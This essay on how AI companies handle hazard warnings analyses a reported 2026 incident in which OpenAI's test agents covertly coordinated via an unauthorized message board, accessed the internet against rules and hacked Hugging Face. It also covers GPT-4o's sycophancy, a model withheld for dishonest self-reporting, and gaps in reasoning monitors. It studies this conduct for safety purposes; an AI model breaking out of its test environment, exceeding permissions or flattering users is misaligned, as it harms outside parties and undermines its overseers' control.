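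Anthropic's postmortem of its 2025 failures has limits as an account of human decisions. It uses "we" throughout, so a reader can't tell whether the people who saw the complaints also knew about the server change. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) recounts how, seven months later, Anthropic traced another month of complaints, this time about its coding tool, to three product changes, none of them in the systems that had failed in 2025. When an incident resembles an earlier one, Google advises asking whether the team chose the right actions the first time. The causes here were different, but in both cases it would be worth asking who reads users' complaints and what they can do about them.

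Anthropic also risked less by being frank than OpenAI did a year later, because worse answers annoy customers but rarely lead to a state lawsuit.

### OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, 2026, about five weeks after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research released their outside review the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company's report is 37 pages long and the outside review is 91.

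OpenAI's report gives the agents' actions almost minute by minute but says very little about the staff. The clearest human decision it describes came on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. After a security alert, responders found that agents in an evaluation were using an internal server as a message board. The on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". The report doesn't explain why, and it leaves out what the staff expected the agents to do next, what they would have lost by stopping the run, and whether anyone on call had the authority to stop it.

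The report could have been more useful with one more sentence, such as this invented one, "The on-call engineer had seen two similar alerts that month, both harmless, and didn't know who could stop a research run." That sentence names nobody and gives the company two things to fix. OpenAI's plan to clarify who can pause or end an activity suggests that unclear authority may have been part of the problem, but the report doesn't state this.

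OpenAI's postmortem also gives little detail about an earlier sighting. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know about the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writes that the team decided not to pass the information up, but OpenAI's wording doesn't establish this. The team may have thought the activity was a harmless curiosity, told a manager who ignored it, or been afraid of delaying the work. Clearer rules on when to escalate would help a team that was unsure whether to tell anyone, but they would do much less for a team whose manager ignored its report.

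Mowshowitz complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from either the models or OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), does quote the agents, including one that considered that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Readers can see an agent's doubts at the time, but not those of any employee who saw what the agents were doing.

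The two documents also differ in how much fault they admit. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The shorter account says they "should have", which, unlike "could have", admits that people ought to have acted differently.

Lawyers may be part of the explanation. OpenAI's report describes outside counsel, and experts hired to assist counsel, as key partners in the response. Investigators who work for lawyers often write less down, as Schwarcz and colleagues found with data breaches. The legal risk was real, since California sued OpenAI in November. Publicity is another deterrent. Axios took the headline of *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) from the little that OpenAI disclosed about its staff.

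OpenAI also presented the report as covering technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how its staff had detected and responded to the incident. Publishing the technical lessons first was reasonable, because other companies needed to know about the danger quickly. But interviewing staff was the more urgent part of the review, because memories are lost faster than logs.

Some of the actions in the report are too vague to check, like improving the "coverage, sensitivity, and consistency" of the models used in alignment training, and the published list gives no owners or completion dates. One excellent action is that responders to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof back on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what happened before the *Challenger* launch.

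That rule probably matters more than the better monitoring the report stresses. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But staff had already received an alert on June 27, investigated it and let the run continue. An earlier or more urgent alert would have helped only if the people receiving it had drawn a different conclusion.

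### What the outside reviewers were allowed to examine

An outside review might have filled the gap. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three people could do in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist. They took no payment, and they describe how they worked and what could have gone wrong more candidly than OpenAI does in its report.

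OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged them. None was about a human decision. The review officially covered June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The late-May sighting was therefore too early to be in scope, and none of the questions covered the June 27 decision. The reviewers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mainly to understand the agents and the data.

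The reviewers also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. It supplied about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, but they couldn't search its systems themselves or run the main model involved. They had far too much to read, so they did much of the analysis with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that these agents made errors and may have been too charitable to the agents they were studying. The first visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the reviewers back twice and gave them more data, which changed their understanding considerably.

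OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, except a general description of the terms. The reviewers state that they point out every removal that was important to their conclusions. One removal they point out concerns how the main model was trained and used.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that it chose the investigators and decided what they saw. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US air crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to be able to search training data for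 earlier incidents of the same kind, and ideally to retrain models without parts of that data.

Such access would reveal more about why the agents misbehaved. Finding out why people let them continue would be easier, but would require an eighth question: what did each person who saw this activity before the break-in think it was, and whom did they tell? NTSB investigators routinely ask crews similar questions, along with questions about their training and workload. At OpenAI, the interviewer would also need to promise that answers wouldn't reach anyone's manager. Since the dismissals in October, some staff might want that promise in writing.

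## How to train engineers with cases

Most of the people who could learn from a postmortem were not involved in the incident. Case-based training tries to reach them so that they can recognize similar problems in their own projects.

AI companies repeat old failures, including their own. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) lists several examples. Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled Black men as primates in 2021. Tesla's Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles in 2018 and a stationary roadworks vehicle in 2022. Feffer and colleagues think a major reason is that developers don't know about earlier harms, and so fail to imagine similar ones in a new product. That can't be the whole explanation, because Tesla knew about its own crashes. People can know about an incident but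 be unable to fix its cause, or not see that it applies to what they are building.

### How a remembered case helps

Waples, Antes and colleagues (2009), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction*, use a theory from the computer scientist Janet Kolodner to explain how cases teach. Cases give learners a stock of experiences to draw on in new situations. An engineer who has read the rule "Give an agent only the access it needs" may agree with it but not think of it while copying a password into a script. Studying how a copied password led to 340 lost records makes the engineer more likely to remember the rule at that moment.

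But the engineer has to remember that a harmless shortcut in the invented incident became dangerous when the agent gained a new ability. An engineer who remembers only that the incident involved a password will look only for passwords, and won't spot the same pattern in an email assistant or a payment system.

People often fail to apply a lesson from one setting to another without help. In experiments that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980, participants read a story and then tried to solve a puzzle that had the same solution in a different setting. Many didn't use the story until the experimenters hinted that it might help. Trainers should therefore give engineers a similar hint by asking them where the case applies to their own work.

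### Running a session

An hour and a half is enough for a session with six to ten engineers. The facilitator tells the story up to the decision, including only what the people involved knew at the time. The invitation shouldn't give away the ending, because engineers who know that a crash is coming will find the warning signs obvious. If the case is famous, the facilitator can change the names and the product.

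Before anyone speaks, each learner writes down what they would do, how sure they are, and what information would change their mind. As in a premortem, writing first stops the earliest speaker from setting everyone else's answer. It also helps after the outcome is revealed, when people tend to believe they would have seen it coming. A written answer such as "Approve, 80 percent sure" makes that belief hard to maintain.

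The facilitator opens the discussion by asking for the best argument for going ahead. If nobody can think of one, the facilitator has probably told the story badly, since the people in it did go ahead. It may help to add the pressures they faced, such as a waiting customer or a senior colleague who had said it was fine.

Then the facilitator reveals the outcome. The group picks out the facts that pointed to it beforehand and agrees on a sentence that describes the pattern without mentioning the technology.

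The last step is the one that courses usually leave out. Each learner spends ten minutes alone, naming the nearest likeness in the system they are working on now and a check that would show whether the likeness is real. An engineer on an email assistant might write:

> Our filter for hidden instructions reads only the text of a message. That was enough until March, when we let the assistant open attachments. On Thursday I'll put an instruction in an attachment and see whether the assistant obeys it.

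If the assistant obeys, the engineer has found a hazard and has evidence of it. Engineers who see no similarity between the case and their own system should say which feature of the case their system lacks. The answer should be something a colleague can check, such as "Our agent can't write to any database," rather than "We're more careful than that."

The closest match to the case in a learner's own work may be a shortcut they took themselves, and some people won't want to read that out. They can send it to the company's confidential channel afterwards. For the matches that are read out, the facilitator should note who is doing which check and by when, or no one will act on what the learners wrote on their sheets.

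### Choosing the cases

Some cases should not end in disaster. If they all do, engineers learn to answer "stop" every time and can get full marks without weighing the evidence as they would have to at work. In one case, a team might go ahead after a worrying test result and turn out to be right, because it had a good reason to think the test was faulty. In another, a team might delay for a month over a warning that came to nothing.

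Near misses make useful cases because people tend to judge them as successes. Six weeks before TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain, a United crew narrowly missed the same one. The United flight makes a good case if the facilitator stops after the safe landing and asks what United should do next. Learners who would warn only United's own pilots, as the airline did, can then hear about the TWA crash.

If a case has an obvious villain, learners can decide that they would never behave like that and stop thinking. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a better case from healthcare. Developers built a model to pick out high-risk patients for extra care, and used each patient's past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. In the United States, Black patients spend less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much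 care they needed. The developers were worried about bias and still missed it. AI engineers can ask what their own system uses as a stand-in, and for whom it might be wrong.

Cases from the learners' own company are the hardest to dismiss, because the learners use the same tools and answer to the same managers as the people involved. They are also the most likely to embarrass a colleague in the room. The company should use incidents whose postmortems are finished, ask the people involved for permission, and choose cases from other teams so that learners don't already know how they end. A case from outside the company is safer for the first session.

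Cases with enough detail for training are hard to find. By 2023, the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of over 400 incidents. But the news reports behind most entries seldom explain what the engineers knew when they made their decisions, so a facilitator can't tell the story from their point of view. That is a reason to use cases from aviation, where investigators publish long accounts of who decided what.

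### A worked example: the Boeing 737 MAX

Barkett and colleagues' account of the 737 MAX suits this format because it describes several small decisions. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing could either design a new aircraft or modify the 737. Modifying it was quicker and cheaper. Regulators could also certify the modified aircraft as a variant of the existing 737, which would spare airlines expensive simulator training for their pilots.

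The new engines were larger and changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated by adding software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down. MCAS was originally meant to act only in rare situations when the nose was pointing steeply upwards. During development, Boeing gave it more control over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Each change was assessed as acceptable.

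The facilitator stops here and asks the learners whether they would approve the last of these changes. The learners know that earlier assessments found no serious problem, that airlines expect an aircraft their pilots can fly without simulator training, and that a similar system already works on the KC-46 military tanker. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing itself told regulators that the system's successful record on the tanker was sufficient evidence. Many learners will probably approve the change, perhaps after asking for one more test.

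In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two 737 MAX flights, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302. The pilots couldn't override it, and 346 people died. The 737 MAX's version of MCAS differed in important ways from the tanker's, and nobody had explained the differences to the pilots. Airlines and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

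Learners often want to settle on the single sensor as the mistake. It was a serious one, but an engineer who remembers only that will go back to work and count sensors. The more general problem is that people judged a powerful system using evidence about a weaker or different one. An AI engineer should leave the session with this question: **What could this system do when we collected the evidence that it was safe, and what can it do now?**

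For the invented coding agent, the comparison might look like this:

| On the 737 MAX | On the coding agent | What the engineer can check |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS began as a minor system, and Boeing gave it more authority | The agent began by editing files, and later gained database commands | Whether anyone has repeated the safety tests since the last new permission |
| It depended on one sensor | One automatic monitor decides when to halt the agent | What the agent does if the monitor fails or gives a wrong reading |
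| Boeing relied on the tanker's record | The team relies on a year without incidents, most of it with an older model | Which of the year's results came from the current model |
| Pilots didn't know about key differences | Customers approve changes without knowing that the agent has new tools | What a few customers think the agent can do |

Learners may disagree about whether anyone in the case acted badly. Barkett and colleagues present it as normalization of deviance, which can happen without wrongdoing. But Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities, and congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. The facilitator shouldn't pretend everybody was innocent. It is more useful to ask who could see the whole sequence of changes and who saw only the change in front of them, because an engineer on an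 AI team may well be in the second group.

The comparison can also mislead. An engineer who has just studied air crashes may see the flaws of MCAS in systems that don't share them. For example, an agent with a single monitor may be safe if it can't do anything harmful. Each comparison therefore needs a check that could prove it wrong.

### What courses change

Engineering teachers often use case studies, but researchers have rarely tested how well they work, according to *A Multi-level Review of Engineering Ethics Education*. The largest body of evidence comes from ethics courses. These are an imperfect match because they teach people to recognize and reason about wrongdoing, and many hazards don't involve any.

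Waples and colleagues combined 38 results from 25 business ethics programmes, with 6,791 participants, and found a small average effect (d = 0.29). Case-based courses had a larger average effect (0.54) than traditional classroom teaching (0.39). However, these were different courses with different students, and no experiment assigned people to one format or the other. Results for the case-based courses also varied widely, with a 95 percent range from −0.41 to 1.48. These findings give a company a mild reason to prefer cases to lectures. Watts and colleagues' 2017 meta-analysis of ethics courses for scientists reported a larger average effect than the one for business courses.

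The effect depended heavily on what the researchers measured:

| Outcome | Number of results | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning | 10 | 0.76 |
| Perceptions of other people's ethics | 5 | 0.37 |
| Judging whether an action is ethical | 9 | 0.24 |
| Awareness of ethical issues | 2 | 0.24 |
| Perceptions of one's own ethics | 8 | 0.17 |
| Ethical behaviour | 2 | −0.86 |

The last figure comes from only 251 people, and "behaviour" in this analysis meant choosing which action one would take. Nobody watched the participants at work. Two results can't show that ethics courses make people behave worse, but they leave a company without evidence that the courses improve behaviour. The gains are largest on tests of reasoning, and Waples and colleagues point out that a manager's moral reasoning has little bearing on actual decisions, because so many outside forces act on the manager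 at the time.

They found that courses shorter than a month had an average effect of 1.04, against 0.31 for those lasting five months or more. Voluntary courses did better than mandatory ones (0.57 against 0.28), and the two results for training done for compliance averaged 0.12. Courses with four or more learning activities did better than those with fewer. A short, voluntary workshop with several activities therefore seems sensible, though people who volunteer may be keener to learn, and those who took short courses may have been tested before they forgot the material.

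Waples and colleagues also recommend teaching the typical problems people face and strategies for handling them. Courses that covered typical problems averaged 0.57, and those that didn't averaged −0.14. Courses that left out strategies, ethical standards or areas of ethics also averaged −0.14, with the same number of results and participants in each comparison. The same few weak courses apparently left out all four topics, so the comparisons can't show which omission mattered.

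### A class with the AI Incident Database

Feffer and colleagues tested an 80-minute class that was closer to AI work. Thirty-six students on a graduate course about AI and society took part, and 30 of them completed questionnaires before and after the class. Most had a technical background, and 73 percent had no earlier training in AI ethics. Each student browsed ten incidents in the database, chose one, and answered questions such as who was responsible, who was harmed and what happened afterwards. Teams of four then looked for a recent incident that was not in the database and submitted a report on it.

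Two-thirds of the students said the class had made them more motivated to take the course, and none said it had made them less motivated. One student hadn't realized how many things had gone wrong in industries where they didn't expect it. After the class, more students chose safety or accountability as the most urgent value for AI, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Five of the ten students with earlier ethics training chose accountability afterwards, compared with one of the 20 without it.

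This is an early result about awareness, and nobody checked whether the students later built anything differently. The study had no control group, two of the three researchers taught on the course, and the students had chosen an elective on the subject. The students also searched for other people's incidents but never had to compare one with a project of their own, which is the most important step for finding hazards. An AI company could keep most of the exercise and replace the search for a new incident with that comparison.

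Feffer and colleagues suspect that the students' priorities changed because the database contains so many self-driving car accidents and similar failures. If they are right, whoever picks the cases influences what engineers worry about. A company that trains its staff only on data leaks will probably get reports of data leaks and little else. It could instead choose cases about hazards its developers tend to overlook, starting with malicious use.

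### Practising what to say

An engineer who recognizes a hazard still has to interrupt someone to point it out. Hospitals have tried to teach this by having staff rehearse in a simulated operating room where an actor or colleague does something unsafe. Researchers can then watch what people do, which is a better measure than asking them what they would do.

The results are mixed. *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) reports a randomized experiment with 71 practising anesthesiologists on a mandatory crisis management course. Thirty-five attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation, and the other 36 attended it afterwards. The workshop covered the reasons for speaking up, ways to start the conversation and a set of steps to follow, and it included role-play. The simulation presented three problems,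 one each from a surgeon, a nurse and another anesthesiologist. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups in speaking up about any of them.

A study with groups of this size could have missed a modest effect. But a randomized trial with maternity nurses, *Simulation-based education to train learners to "speak up" in the clinical environment* (Oner, Fisher and Atallah, 2018), also found no difference.

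Pian-Smith and colleagues had more success teaching anesthesia residents the two-challenge rule, under which a person who gets no proper answer to a concern raises it again and then goes to somebody else. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* compares their study with Raemer's. The residents spoke up better after the training, but the researchers had told them there would be chances to practise speaking up, and had expected much higher scores. Residents, who are still in training, may also have been easier to teach than doctors with years of settled habits.

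In both studies, participants were less likely to challenge the nurse than the doctors, which fear of a superior can't explain. The review suggests that participants didn't fully understand what the nurse's job involved. AI engineers might similarly overlook a mistake by someone whose work they don't understand, such as a data labeller or a lawyer, so the person who makes the mistake in a role-play shouldn't always be the boss.

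Afterwards, Raemer's participants discussed what had held them back. They mentioned uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes about other people on the team, how well they knew the person, respect for that person's experience, and possible repercussions. Studying cases might reduce uncertainty, which is a problem of judgment. A script may be more useful when the obstacle is respect for experience, because it gives a junior person acceptable words for contradicting a senior one. Participants said that having a set of steps helped, although the workshop that taught one made no measurable difference.

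For an AI team, a script can be as short as a fact, a consequence and a request: "The sandbox can reach live customer records. If tonight's run goes wrong, it could delete them. Can we hold the run until I've changed the password?" In the role-play, a colleague plays a busy product lead and brushes this off with something people at the company actually say, such as "It's only a test." The engineer repeats the concern with the evidence and, if that fails, calls whoever has the authority to stop the run. The company has to tell engineers who that is before the session.

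Engineers also need to know what counts as speaking up. *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’* suggests that hospitals still struggle to get people to speak up after years of effort, partly because people don't agree on what it means. An engineer who asks "Are we sure about the sandbox?" may think they have raised a concern, while the product lead takes it as an idle question.

A company shouldn't judge the training by how much people enjoyed it or how willing they say they are to speak up. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* describes a trial by Stutz and colleagues in which operating-room staff liked simulation training on hygiene much better than a video and reported being more willing to speak up. Neither method significantly improved their knowledge of hygiene or their psychological safety.

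It is better to set up a situation and see who objects. In *U Can't Touch This*, Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022) had a doctor deliberately break minor hygiene rules while anesthesia teams worked on a manikin. Both groups then received information about hygiene, and one also thought about what stops them from speaking up and learned a simple way of doing it, so the researchers could separate the effect of knowing the rules from the effect of practice. An AI company could copy this in a mock release meeting where somebody presents safety results that plainly come from last month's model. All the engineers would have studied the 737 MAX, and half would also have rehearsed a script for speaking up. The company would count how many in each half pointed out the problem.

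Even a good result there would come from a meeting with nothing at stake. Training leaves the launch date, the bonuses and the product lead's authority unchanged, so an engineer who has rehearsed an objection may correctly judge that raising it would hurt their career. Even a well-phrased concern may get a poor response. Jones, Blake and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions promoting employee “speaking-up” within healthcare workplaces*, note considerable evidence that healthcare staff who speak up may be ignored. Product leads should therefore play themselves in the role-plays and practise pausing the run while someone checks, which will be easier in training than in launch week, when a delay would have consequences for them.

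## Making a reported hazard change the release decision

A product lead who has practised pausing a run may still hear a real warning in launch week and carry on. By then somebody has noticed the hazard, judged it serious and told a person who could act on it. The only remaining step is for that person to act, and premortems, reporting channels and training do little to make that happen. At OpenAI in 2025 and 2026, warnings failed at several different steps, though in one case test results stopped a release.

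### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

The two employees who e-mailed OpenAI's executives about poorly monitored tests got an answer only about the release schedule. They said the company added no security measures, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report.

Other people at OpenAI saw more specific signs later:

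| Date in 2026 | What happened | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees warned executives about weak monitoring of tests | Acting |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Judging or telling |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to agents in an evaluation and found their message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop | Judging, then telling |
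| July 5 | After an outage, responders found a serious break-in on an internal server. They repaired it, and evaluations resumed on July 7 | Judging |
| July 11 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Noticing |
| July 16 to 20 | Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected it with its own agents on July 20 | Noticing |

In their e-mails, the employees described a gap that OpenAI later acknowledged. The company had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but OpenAI says the software did not run on the evaluations in the incident. The Times report doesn't specify which tests the employees meant, so acting on their warning might not have prevented the break-in. But they had identified the kind of hazard involved in the incident, and the people they told had the authority to address it.

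The late-May sighting is harder to interpret because OpenAI has published little about it. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI "knew" at that point, but one team knew, which is not the same as the company knowing.

By July 5, people inside the company had seen the message board at least twice, but the leaders handling that day's incident hadn't been told of either sighting. A shared list of strange agent behaviour might have connected the sightings if anyone opening an incident had been required to search it.

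On July 5 people acted on the finding that a server had a security hole, and OpenAI repaired it. That finding was too narrow. If they had concluded that agents in the evaluation were working together to get out of their test environment, they would have had a reason to keep the evaluation switched off. OpenAI writes that it didn't yet understand the wider implications. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

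Even after the break-in, OpenAI was slow to recognize what had happened. Fortune reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to connect those systems to the attack.

If OpenAI had stopped the run on June 27, it would have lost part of an evaluation. By late August it had shut down the model mainly responsible, paused some of its training and put its largest planned training run on hold. The on-call staff couldn't have foreseen this, and if most of the alerts they investigated were harmless, stopping a run for each one would also have disrupted a lot of work.

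OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them, according to 杨 (2026) in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. This doesn't address the employees' complaint, since they had already reached top executives without a special channel.

The company's new response plan is more relevant. Besides setting clearer rules for escalating and pausing, it will specify who can approve restarting a run, which could have made a difference on July 7. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people alerted don't answer. None of this would have helped much with the e-mails, because the executives already had the authority they needed.

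Other companies have reason to make similar plans. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

### When good numbers overrule an uneasy tester

A warning can also fail because it is vague and the evidence against it looks precise. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

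OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns. It later called this "the wrong call" and began withdrawing the update on April 28.

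The testers had noticed something and told the right people, but "it feels off" isn't a hazard finding, because it doesn't specify a harm and nobody can verify it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have checked their impression, although some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model.

The A/B test's good results were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The test relied on things like thumbs-up ratings and how people used the model, and people often like being agreed with, so a model could do well because it was sycophantic. OpenAI thinks that similar ratings, newly added to the model's training, probably helped cause the problem. Before overruling a tester because of a good result, a developer should ask whether the hazard could have produced that result.

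A short hold would give testers a fairer chance to find evidence for a concern. An uneasy tester could, for example, have two working days to find ten conversations in which the model encourages something harmful. If the tester can't find any, the release goes ahead and the concern stays on record. The GPT-4o update was out for about four days before the rollback began, so a two-day delay would have been small by comparison, though the testers might not have found the problem in that time.

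OpenAI promised afterwards to block launches based on testers' judgments, even when A/B tests look good. That promise wouldn't have covered the evaluation on June 27, 2026, because there was no launch to block. Models can now do harm during testing, so a decision to start or continue a test needs some of the same scrutiny as a release.

### Why people hear bad news and carry on

The 2014 experiment on the deaf effect showed that the response to bad news can depend on who brings it. Older research on the tendency to put more money or effort into a failing plan suggests that the response also depends on who chose the plan.

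In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial vice-president. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, then learned how well that division had done since. The others read that somebody else had made the choice. All of them then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. On average, they gave the division that had received the first grant these amounts:

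| | Division had done well | Division had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student had chosen it | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| Somebody else had chosen it | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

Students gave about $3.7 million more to a failing division if they had picked it themselves than if they had inherited it. Both groups read the same bad results, so the results can't explain the difference. Staw argues that the students who picked the division wanted to justify their first decision, which is a form of motivated reasoning.

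The participants were students spending imaginary money, not managers of a software project, and later experiments haven't always found the same effect. Still, an executive who set a launch date and then hears that the product is dangerous is in a similar position, so it would be better for someone else to respond to the report.

The executives who replied to the two OpenAI employees may have understood the warning and decided that the schedule mattered more, in which case they were not deaf in this sense. More evidence would help to persuade someone who doubts that the hazard is real, but it takes a rule or a superior to stop an executive who accepts that it is real and goes ahead anyway.

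### A release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, test results did stop OpenAI from launching GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it kept to its permissions and the other of how it reported its own actions.

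These findings were easier to act on than the testers' unease in 2025 because they came from named tests and could be compared with an earlier model's results. OpenAI also had an older model it could keep selling.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the delay to the tests alone. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised, but also describes the pressure on the company that week. OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Under less pressure, OpenAI might have responded to the same two results by releasing the model with a warning.

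Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* but objects that a private company shouldn't be making this decision. The objection matters for hazard reporting because a company that stopped one release would still be free to go ahead with the next despite a reported hazard.

Some employees expect that to happen. In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Researchers and other staff feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

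OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when this was costly, and that it had already delayed part of one model's training to improve security. The sources were anonymous and had chosen to talk to a reporter, so their views may not be typical. But engineers who think executives have already made up their minds have little reason to write a report.

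### Getting an answer that deals with the hazard

A company can start by naming the person who must answer each serious report in writing and setting a deadline. The rule also has to cover what the answer contains, because the OpenAI employees did get an answer. "We need to release on time" gives a reason not to stop, but it doesn't address whether the warning is true. The person should state whether they accept the finding, what they will do about it and what evidence would change their mind. If they miss the deadline, the run or release should stop, because otherwise the easiest way to continue would be to ignore the report.

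A signed answer, like a frank hazard report, can become evidence in a lawsuit, so some executives will refuse to sign or will have lawyers write an answer with no substance. Others may take the hazard more seriously because their name is on the answer.

Stopping conditions work best if the team writes them down before it sees any results, because people can find good reasons to discount a bad result once they have it. In a 1992 experiment, Simonson and Staw found that students were less inclined to keep funding a losing product when they had first set a minimum target and agreed to change course if the product missed it. Judging students on how they made their decision rather than on its outcome also helped.

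A condition can only cover a hazard that somebody has thought of, though. OpenAI could not have set a limit on sycophancy in 2025 without a test for it. If the team compares each model only with the previous one and allows it to be two percentage points worse, the fifth release could be ten points worse than the original model without breaking the rule. The team should therefore keep one fixed limit as well.

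The third safeguard is a reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. Some support comes from banking. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that they were more likely to write off bad loans after their senior managers changed. New managers had less reason to defend the old loans, but a troubled bank may also replace its managers and clean up its accounts for other reasons.

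An independent reviewer who gets blamed for accidents but no credit for successful launches will tend to say no. One solution is to let the reviewer stop a release for three working days, after which a senior executive can overrule them, but only in writing. This keeps a reviewer from blocking every release, but it also means a determined executive can go ahead with a hazardous one after a three-day delay.

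A route to the board is meant for that situation, but it may not be enough. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who say that staff took security worries to OpenAI's top leaders and its board, starting before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The staff mainly feared that outsiders could steal the company's secrets, which is a different hazard from the one in the e-mails. Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security, and some thought the warnings had made little difference.

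Directors usually depend on executives for information. A board would learn more if no executives were in the room when it questioned the person who reported the hazard. It could also ask for a list of every hazard whose deadline has passed. Directors can't read every report, so the route to the board should be for hazards on which an executive has overruled the reviewer. Employees who use it may damage their relations with their managers, and some at OpenAI may not want to use it after October's dismissals.

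Finally, people who disagree with a decision should be able to put their reasons on record, with a probability that the company can check later. For example, an engineer might write, "I think there is a 20 percent chance that this agent exposes customer data within six months." If the engineer gives that figure for ten releases, about two should go wrong. If none does, the engineer is probably too pessimistic. If six do, the executives should have listened. Ten releases are too few to measure the engineer's accuracy precisely, and if the company fixes a release because of the warning, it learns little about whether the forecast was right. Signing an objection is also risky, so people should be able to file objections through the confidential channel.

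### Deciding which incidents to read first

None of these rules works if nobody has time to read the reports. Mills (2026) reports in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that by late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Suppose a company has 20,000 incidents and each takes ten minutes to read. Reading them all would take more than 3,300 hours. Ten people who each spent 30 hours a week on it would need about 11 weeks, and a serious incident near the bottom of the pile would wait almost that long.

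The company therefore has to sort the incidents before people read them closely. It is more useful to sort them by whether the activity is still going on, what the agent could have reached if it had continued, and whether anyone has seen this kind of behaviour before than by the damage they did. A new kind of behaviour deserves an early look, and so does a familiar one that keeps coming back after a supposed fix. Sorting by damage would be a mistake because the message board had done no visible damage when people first saw it.

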